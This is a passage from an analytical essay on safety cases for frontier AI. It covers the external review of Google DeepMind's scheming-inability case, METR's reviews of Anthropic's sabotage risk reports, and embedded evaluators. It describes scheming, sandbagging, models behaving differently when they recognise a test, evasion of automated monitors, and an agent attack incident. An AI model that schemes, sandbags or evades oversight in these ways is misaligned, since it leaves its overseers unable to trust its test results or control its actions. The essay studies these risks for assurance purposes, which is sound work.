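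The numbers may still help a developer decide what to work on. In the example, settling the doubt about detecting attacks would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while settling the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. A developer could reasonably start with detection even if it believed none of the three figures. A board deciding whether to approve a release can't use the numbers this way, because its decision depends on whether the total is right.

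### Is the comparison fair to AI?

Barrett and colleagues note that car and aircraft standards indicate how much assurance a given level of risk requires, and that frontier AI has no equivalent. Anyone who complains that AI safety cases fall short of nuclear standards therefore has to say which standard, and for which use. This is a good reply to the charge that developers are breaking an existing rule, but it doesn't justify having no rule. Starr and Layfield used everyday dangers and public opinion to consider how much risk is tolerable, and a government could do the same for AI without waiting for an accident.

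The lack of an accident record matters more for checking that a limit has been met than for setting one. The FAA trusts its mixture of numbers and design rules because decades of flights have shown that aircraft built this way are acceptably safe. AI developers have no similar record showing that their methods produce safe systems, and a committee can't create one by setting a numerical limit.

Developers could instead appeal to ALARP, which leaves room for judgement about what is reasonable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", so even conventional engineers often have to rely on judgement for critical software. But Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers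 who merely follow a standard may overlook ways to reduce risk that measuring reliability would have revealed. He accepts that measurement won't always be practical.

ALARP is also stricter than it sounds, because an operator can argue about reasonable cost only after showing that its risk is below the ceiling. Nobody has set that ceiling for frontier AI, so a developer that appeals to ALARP is skipping this step.

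## Defeaters: what happened when safety engineers attacked a published AI safety case

A safety case improves only if somebody addresses the defeaters its critics find. When engineers call the attacks on AI safety cases illustrative, they mean that the work has usually ended with a list of doubts.

### From a doubt to an accepted risk

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, asks for three kinds of check. Reviewers test whether the argument holds together, search for defeaters, and then assess the doubts that survive. A single defeater goes through four steps, which the insulin pump can illustrate with some invented details:

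1. Somebody finds the doubt, which here is the patient who skips lunch after a correct dose.
2. The manufacturer answers the doubt or changes something. More bench tests of the limiter won't help, because the limiter works. The manufacturer could narrow its claim to patients who eat regular meals, or add a glucose sensor that pauses the pump when blood sugar drops.
3. The manufacturer records what remains. The sensor lags a few minutes behind the blood, so a very fast drop could still hurt someone. The record says how likely that is and what would reopen the question.
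4. A named person accepts the remaining risk, or refuses to.

The second step often leads back to the first, because the new sensor can fail and somebody should ask what happens then. The search can end with small doubts unresolved, but only if somebody has assessed and accepted them.

Engineers outside AI don't always keep good records of this either. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers and found the handling of defeaters largely ad hoc. They propose a standard card for each defeater that would show who raised the doubt and against which version of the system, how far the fix works, what risk is left, and whether anyone has resolved the doubt. They have tried the card on two systems of their own but haven't yet tested it with other users. Even so, it shows how much a bare list of defeaters leaves out. A reader who finds "the sensor may lag" on such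 a list can't tell whether the manufacturer fixed the problem, accepted it or forgot about it.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way, so the company didn't need to prove that the model's goals were good.

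The main published attack on this case is by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. As they lay it out, the argument has two branches. Write H for "the model causes severe harm", S for "the model is as good at stealth as the best humans", and A for "the model has at least basic situational awareness", meaning that it knows facts about its own circumstances and can use them. Then:

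H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The logic is sound, because if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, the model can't cause severe harm. A critic therefore has to attack one of the premises or show that the conclusion is narrower than it looks.

Google DeepMind supported the first premise partly by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, it cited expert opinion. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

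The "or" in the second premise makes the argument look stronger than it is. Suppose a reader thinks that, for each ability, there is a 10% chance the model has it despite failing the tests. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But both doubts concern the same kind of test. If a single flaw, such as the model failing on purpose, could spoil both sets of results, the chance could be as high as 10%.

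The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, because either one might be enough. For example, a model with no situational awareness of its own could get the facts it needs from its prompt. This is an objection to the first premise. Showing that both abilities are missing would also be harder for the developer. With the same 10% doubt about each ability, and if those doubts are independent, the developer could be 99% confident that at least one is missing but only about 81% confident that both are.

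### How the review worked

Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They came from City St George's, the AI Governance Taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, and SaferAI. Between them they knew system safety, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top claim before they began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

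To counter confirmation bias, the engineers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe. Each first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle too early on one view. Two then went through the logic, each taking one branch and criticising the other's results, while others checked the cited literature, weighed the test results or looked for ways a model could cause harm.

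### A claim without boundaries

Google DeepMind didn't define severe harm in the safety case. In another paper it described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't test a claim without a threshold, so they drew one from a New York law and British government guidance. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion in losses.

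Google DeepMind also did not describe the system its claim was about. A model inside a company works with prompts, stored memory, software tools, monitoring and human reviewers. The safety case's reviewers described the system themselves, listing eleven components, and found that the tests covered only one, the language model itself. The other ten could make up for abilities the model lacks. It might learn about its surroundings gradually from notes kept between sessions, or carry out a series of steps that each look harmless to a monitor.

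"Internal deployment" was just as vague. It could mean deployment to Google DeepMind's staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. The reviewers rated the stakes as high because the possible harm was severe, many systems might be exposed, and nobody could be sure of controlling a model that hides what it is doing.

They also looked for ways an internal model could cause severe harm, and some of these needed neither stealth nor situational awareness. An employee might give a coding agent far more access than its task requires, or turn off the prompts for a person to confirm each action. Over time, staff might hand so much work to AI that they no longer understood their own systems well enough to step in.

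The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, though the text often says the case is only about scheming. The reviewers understood that the company chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about routes to severe harm other than scheming. Narrowing the claim would be easy, but another safety case would then have to cover those routes.

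### The defeaters Google DeepMind had already found

The reviewers published twenty defeaters and credited ten of them to Google DeepMind itself. The company had pointed out that an AI might act faster than its overseers, that it might get weaker oversight than employees do, and that the human results it used for comparison were few and noisy. It had also noted that the tests might understate what the model could do.

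Disclosing these problems is much better than hiding them, and few developers had been so open. But Google DeepMind said its conclusion would still hold for the near future, without estimating the risk from any of the ten defeaters or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

This is the review's strongest finding because it doesn't depend on a preferred notation or on how Google might use the model. Google had raised the doubts itself, so it could hardly dismiss them as a hostile reading.

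### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The employee analogy depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as support for this. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting the claim, and they offered two counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the estimated losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past the ordinary controls and reached a system with a great deal of power, without anyone in the company needing to be good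 at hiding it.

Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, but Google DeepMind could argue that a day of crashed computers didn't "significantly harm humanity". However, the company had set no threshold itself, so it has little basis for objecting that the reviewers chose one.

The objection that both events were accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate harm, is less persuasive. If a faulty change can get through by mistake, a model that meant harm could submit the same change and would only have to hide its reasons. But the accidents don't show that a model could do this repeatedly, or that it could do it after investigators had started looking.

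The reviewers mention only in passing a better example, a trader at the French bank Société Générale whose concealed, unauthorised positions cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008. The concealment was deliberate and took place under ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above $1 billion. Google DeepMind could still say that the trader was unusually skilled at concealment, but it would then have to explain how it measures that skill.

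### What the tests support

The reviewers used confirmation theory to judge the test results. The idea is to ask how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. With E for the evidence and C for the claim:

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with the specific behaviours they measure would fail 20% of the time. Failure then multiplies the odds that a model lacks those behaviours by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so a reader who started at 50% moves to about 83%. But a model might get its awareness from its prompts and stored memory, which the tests barely cover. Suppose such a model would fail 70% of the time even though it could use that awareness in real use. Failure then multiplies the odds that a model lacks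 the awareness that matters in real use by only 1.36, and the reader moves from 50% to about 58%.

The reviewers gave their verdicts in words rather than figures, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did poorly at what the tests measured, and weak support for the broader claim. They found the discipline of calculating probabilities valuable but the results not directly useful, which fits Graydon and Holloway's poor opinion of such calculations.

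They reached these verdicts partly because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem. In each, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. So Google DeepMind had about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon.

The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative: one on covering up earlier actions and one on getting past an automated monitor. They thought two others counted slightly against Google DeepMind. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. But the reviewers also say this test measures persuasion more than stealth. If so, it shouldn't count for much in either direction.

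### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. Its writers don't have to show that the system will cause harm. The reviewers built three counter-cases.

The first argument is that a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, during the tests. The tests measure only its behaviour, while the safety claim is about its capabilities. The reviewers offer six such arguments and say that any one of them is enough if it is strong. That is fair, since an argument that depends on every step fails if one step does, but it makes a counter-case much easier to write than a safety case.

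The safety engineers ask for too much in places. They fault Google DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, which nobody knows how to do. They also treat civil aviation's one-in-a-billion target as typical for systems that can cause severe harm, although even the top safety integrity level is less strict. It is harder to answer their more modest complaint that Google DeepMind did nothing to counter sandbagging and never worked out how much some sandbagging would change the conclusion.

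The second counter-case concerns human oversight. Google DeepMind assumed that overseers would watch the model at least as well as they watch employees, but gave no details of who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who can shut it down. AI systems can produce more than people have time to read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Overseers get tired and come to trust automated work. The safety engineers add that if a model helps to write the code that monitors it, the oversight is no longer independent.

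In the third counter-case, they argue that tests of a product can't justify its use without assurance about the organisation behind it. Developers keep updating their models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. The organisation also needs someone to check the testing software and someone with the authority to resist commercial pressure. York's engineers make nearly the same point. This counter-case would apply to almost any AI safety case that rests on test results, so it isn't specific to Google DeepMind.

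### How far to trust the review

The reviewers called the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses, and they commended Google DeepMind for making the tests public. They said the gaps they found reflect the state of the field more than a failing of one company.

The reviewers couldn't tell what Google DeepMind had used the safety case for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public description of the model, cites the case and says that an early version didn't reach the company's alert threshold. But in a later framework, published in September 2025, Google described its capability levels for misalignment as "intended for illustration only". The reviewers brainstormed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting the release to heading off regulation. They then judged the case by the standard for a document that supports a deployment decision.

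If the safety case was only research, that standard is too strict in some respects, because a research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a named person who accepts the residual risk. But the employee analogy would still be weak and the eleven tests would still amount to about three, because these are faults in an argument about a real model.

Google's later documents give the reviewers some support. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published five months before the review, Google repeated the argument that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth. It ran the same tests on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google listed misalignment alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, reported that the model had reached none of its critical levels, and judged it acceptable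 to deploy. It also said that it had no explicit risk acceptance criteria for misalignment. Google therefore used the argument in a release document, though it isn't clear how much the argument affected the decision to deploy.

Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the guidance that the reviewers used to check the argument's structure. Several of their findings are that the safety case departs from this guidance, for example by attaching evidence directly to claims. Some of these departures matter, for the same reason that the gap in AISI's cyberattack template mattered. But a model can be safe even if its safety case departs from the guidance, and someone who helped to write the guidance may be quicker to see a departure as serious.

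The reviewers credit the structured method, Assurance 2.0, with revealing the problems, but many of the later findings were already among the doubts they pooled after their first, unstructured reading. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so it may have helped them even then. Yet the readers who spotted problems soonest were those with the most experience of AI and safety work. The reviewers also noticed a few points at the start that they never developed, including that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when in practice the ability might be partial. Nobody ran a comparison with six equally experienced people who had no method, so we don't know how much Assurance 2.0 contributed.

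The review also came too late to affect any decision. Google DeepMind had meant the case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within about four months, but the reviewers published their review eleven months after the case appeared.

### What Google did next

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of work by its safety team and say the company still uses the stealth and situational awareness tests, but don't mention the review. The closest precedents the reviewers cite, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, involved more contact with the developer.

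Some of Google's practice has moved in the direction the reviewers wanted. Its April 2026 framework, published ten days before the date on the review, added a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness, meant to catch significant risks that fall short of its critical levels. Google must assess the residual risk of any model that reaches this level. Google also says that it tries to test models with the supporting software people will probably use with them, which would partly answer the complaint that the earlier tests covered only one component out of eleven. Google could not have been responding to the published review, though Google DeepMind may have seen a draft.

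The new rules still leave a lot to Google's judgement. Google may accept a model at the tracked level if safeguards reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", which it does not quantify. It may also accept the model if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. For internal use, the requirement applies only where Google considers the deployment high-risk.

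That second option depends on what a model tends to do. The reviewers noticed on their first reading that the original safety case left this out. Google DeepMind has since begun to measure it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated red-teamer ran the test. Gemini 3 models also showed noticeably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. The scenarios were artificial and designed to tempt the model, so the rates don't predict behaviour in real use, but they make it harder to treat the misaligned model in the safety case as purely hypothetical.

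The same researchers found that models usually behaved better after recognising that they were being tested. This is direct evidence that Gemini models can act differently under test, although it concerns their conduct rather than their ability. It makes the sandbagging defeater more pressing than when Google DeepMind first listed it.

Shah and Farquhar say that the safety team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into agents that the company uses internally. This answers the second counter-case more concretely than an analogy with employees does. An outside reviewer would still need to know how often the monitors miss something.

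Outsiders may find it harder to repeat the exercise on newer models. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a later model, Google ran its framework tests but published only a quick summary. Google reported gains on misalignment without details and said the model was too inconsistent to reach the critical level. A summary this short doesn't give reviewers enough of the argument to look for defeaters.

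### A robot company that doesn't exist

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield published a second exercise, with a different team, that went beyond the first step. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over twelve weeks, four people played the expert who writes the safety case and the manager who has to decide.

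Barrett and colleagues began by trying to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, as an engineer would reuse the paperwork for a bought-in part. The case didn't fit, because it relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to rule out losses above $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had chosen for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case was really a control argument, because the model's supposed inability depended on who was watching it. They would like developers to supply safety cases that state the conditions of use and that customers can build on, as makers of industrial and railway components do.

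The RobotCorp team therefore designed its own safeguards. Physical limits on the robots would apply regardless of the software's commands. Automated tools, running in a part of the network where the agent couldn't alter them, would check every change to the code. The team kept Google DeepMind's inability argument as a third line of defence, although it considered the argument flawed and planned to remove it.

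#### The one-in-10,000 target

The team's top claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. It divides this allowance among the possible causes:

- harm from human malice: less than 1 in 20,000
- harm from the agent's mistakes: less than 1 in 40,000
- harm from scheming by the agent: less than 1 in 40,000

These add up correctly to 1 in 10,000. The team then splits scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's other systems, such as its finances. It hadn't yet decided how to divide the 1 in 40,000 allowance between them, but it gives all of it to the software, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

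A bigger problem is that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues list this as an open defeater, along with the fact that nobody assessed how confident the company can be in the claim. To derive the figure, the company might start with the risk that factory workers already face from robots with human-written software, and then decide how much the agent may add. Without a derivation, the smaller figures are exact fractions of an arbitrary number. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every quarter, it would be accepting a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year, and the manager would have no way to tell whether that was too much.

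#### Answers on paper

The team closed one of the eighteen defeaters on its main list by replacing the argument it applied to. The other seventeen remained unresolved in some form, but many of them concern the inability argument, which the team meant to drop, so the count makes the problem look worse than it is.

The work on code review shows the second step of the cycle in action. Google DeepMind's argument had assumed that human reviewers could catch a scheming model. The team withdrew that assumption and claimed instead that the whole checking process would catch at least a share E of harmful changes planted as a test. By doing so, it cancelled four defeaters that depended on the old claim:

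- the agent may write better code than any reviewer
- it may produce more than reviewers can read
- it may spread an attack over several harmless-looking changes
- it may sway reviewers with its own descriptions of its work

Other doubts led to changes in the design. One was that harmful code might reach a robot before anyone shut down the agent, so the new process blocks code until it has passed the checks. If the company finds a problem later, it withdraws everything the agent has written since the last verified version. Another doubt was that the agent might improve during the three months, so any new version may only propose changes until the company has tested it again.

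This is what a defeater should do, and the first review had no chance to do it. But not all the cancellations are justified. Two people still review safety-relevant changes under the new process, so it still matters whether the agent can influence those reviewers. Barrett and colleagues raise this doubt again elsewhere in the safety case, noting that the agent's description of a change can steer reviewers even if they don't see its full explanation at first. The team also gave E no value. The new claim is easier to test than the old one, but it will be no better supported until somebody plants harmful changes and counts how many get through.

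The team had gathered none of the evidence for its new controls, so it didn't attempt the third step, assessing the remaining risk, and nobody could take the fourth. Instead, the manager had to decide whether to pay for more work on the controls. An actual company might well do the same, and "not yet" is a reasonable answer to a request to deploy. But the manager would still need to compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, and the team hadn't done that either.

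One of the trial's better ideas concerns the fourth step, where Barrett and colleagues want the person who accepts a risk to show that they understand it. In one proposed test, an expert plants an error in the safety case and the manager has to find it. The people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case might have failed such a test. The team designed tests of this kind but didn't get as far as taking them.

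### Do practice runs count?

Engineers at BlackBerry QNX applied the process to an actual product. When they recorded their doubts, they could question the programmers and change both the code and the working rules. They also had to answer to a certification body.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could do none of this. They could recommend a narrower claim or better tests, but only Google DeepMind could make the changes, and it did not have to respond. The RobotCorp team could change anything because the company was imaginary, but that also meant it could never find out whether a change worked. The criticism that these exercises are illustrative is therefore correct for the first and mostly correct for the second, which reached the second step on paper.

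Defenders of the exercises can reply that every method needs practice before people depend on it, and there is some evidence that practice is helping. Within four months of the first review, the second team had quantified unacceptable harm, defined the system's boundary and tied its claim to a particular version of the model, all things the first reviewers had criticised Google DeepMind for failing to do. It is also much better to find a target with no derivation in an exercise about a fictional factory than in a safety case for a real one.

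But people get better at what they practise. Both teams practised finding doubts, and the second also practised redesign. Neither had to decide whether a developer's answer was good enough, or persuade a manager to delay a launch.

Reviewers may not have much time to practise on inability arguments, which Barrett and colleagues think will probably stop working for the most capable models. They point to a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI company Hugging Face, in which they say the agent showed stealth and situational awareness. If they are right, the next safety case worth attacking will depend on controls. Its defeaters will concern monitors and permissions that outsiders can't inspect from a published paper, so reviewers will need more help from the developer than the first team got.

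Even without that help, another practice run could teach something new if two teams attacked the same safety case separately. Software engineers use a method borrowed from wildlife surveys to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. If one team finds n₁ defeaters, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 20 problems and the other finds 15. If 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25, and the teams have found 23 of them. If only 5 are on both, the estimate rises to 60, and they have found half. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious problems. Barrett and Bloomfield's exercises can't provide even this rough estimate, because only one team attacked each safety case.

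## Binding review: who can refuse a frontier AI safety case

Binding review is review by a body that can keep a system out of use if it rejects the safety case, a power that the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case didn't have. A binding reviewer has to pass three tests:

1. It sees the evidence behind the argument, including evidence the developer keeps from the public.
2. It is independent, so it doesn't need the developer's money or goodwill to do the work, or its permission to report the result.
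3. It can say no, and the system then stays out of use until the developer brings a better argument or a better system.

### How an offshore platform gets permission to operate

Britain's offshore oil regime passes all three tests. The current regulations date from 2015 and descend from the ones that followed Piper Alpha. For a new production platform, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. While the platform is still a design, the operator sends the regulator a description of it. The regulator can raise safety concerns, and the operator has to take account of them.
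2. The operator writes the safety case, consults the workforce's safety representatives, and arranges for independent specialists to check the equipment that prevents major accidents. It submits the case at least six months before it wants to start work.
3. Government inspectors assess the case against published principles. They can ask questions and demand more evidence.
4. The regulator accepts the case or refuses it. An operator who runs the platform without an accepted case commits a criminal offence.
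5. After acceptance, the operator has to follow the case, review it thoroughly at least every five years, and get any major revision accepted too. Inspectors who find serious danger can order work to stop at once.

Operators pay for the inspectors' time but gain little influence by doing so, because they can't choose a more lenient regulator. Wilkinson's defence of safety cases depends on inspectors like these challenging the cases.

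The power to refuse matters even when the regulator doesn't use it. Britain's nuclear regulators have a similar power, and in November 2009 they and their French and Finnish counterparts objected to the design of the EPR, a new French reactor. Its everyday control system and its safety systems were too closely connected, so a single fault might have affected both. For the British version, the designers added a backup safety system that doesn't use computers. In December 2011 the British regulator gave only interim acceptance, with 31 issues left to close, and it gave full acceptance a year later. The designers had a strong reason to close the issues, because they couldn't build the reactor in Britain otherwise.

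### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to doing this kind of assessment for AI. It began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that models Anthropic had already deployed carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They described the exercise as practice for obligations that might apply in future. They didn't call the report a safety case, but it has an objective, arguments, evidence and a stated scope, the four parts that Buhl and colleagues ask for.

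METR's review took about ten weeks. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from the company's tests. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability.

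Another item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and anyone who monitors the reasoning will then see less. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a report without any power to refuse it, since Anthropic apparently hadn't known the right answer until METR asked.

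METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its list of significant issues shrank from six to three as Anthropic revised its report. But METR could interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up the computing behind its models. METR also couldn't publish the answers to the checklist. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but changed nothing.

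The next review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks and was more critical. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) calls that claim "uncertain", partly because a model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave differently in it.

METR also objected to the evidence about what the model could do on its own. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, though, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It wanted a test that could establish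 an upper limit on the model's abilities, and thought such a test was still feasible.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use that record after a release, but one deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have it and would have to rely on the survey and the doubtful tests.

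Anthropic showed METR five passages that it withheld from the public, and METR thought the redactions were reasonable. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review. It didn't use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR said it wanted to end such vetoes. It also published two versions of the review, one for Anthropic's original report and one for the revision, and METR (2026) advises readers to use the first. Readers can therefore see which objections Anthropic addressed only after METR raised them.

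Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and didn't think that this section adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text, but Opus 4.6, which had been on the market for three months, remained available. An offshore inspector who found a platform's safety case inadequate could have kept the platform from starting up.

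The two organisations later disagreed over a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic decides whether they had, a decision that a regulator would make under binding review.

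### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, but the terms were harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

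Anthropic announced its arrangement two days after the Reuters report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would instead let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the rules on publication. Under these rules, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

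This is a clear improvement on March, when Anthropic could have suppressed the whole review. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic also pays METR nothing for the work, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

The commentator SE Gyges still doesn't consider METR independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared office that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The concern is reasonable, since a reviewer may go easy on friends without noticing. But these ties didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic on an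 important question in its adverse review in May.

Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, and the two do have comparable access. But a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't remove the examiner. If METR's staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, they could tell Anthropic and then the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do.

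OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

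The Apollo assessment most resembles the review of a safety case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developer's control. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, they will test four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
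- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These could serve as the main branches of a safety case about scheming. They cover training and internal use, which York's engineers found missing from earlier AI safety cases. OpenAI says that the assessments complement its "safety cases", but doesn't say that anyone outside the company will accept or reject those cases.

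The assessors have incomplete access to the evidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

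Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from employees' accounts. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company delay publication of the kind of evidence that would have exposed the unfinished work on the Nimrod.

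None of the published terms lets an assessor halt a training run or a release, but they do cover a stage that a formal check before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument using the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test. A model can do harm while its developer is still training it, whereas an oil platform can't spill anything before it starts operating. A regulator that copied the offshore rules and required acceptance only before public release would have acted too late for the incident that caused the most alarm in 2026.

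### What the law requires

Outside reviewers get their power to refuse from a law or a contract, and so far neither gives them much over frontier AI. These are the main rules as they stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Main duties on the developer | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
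| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None, but fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
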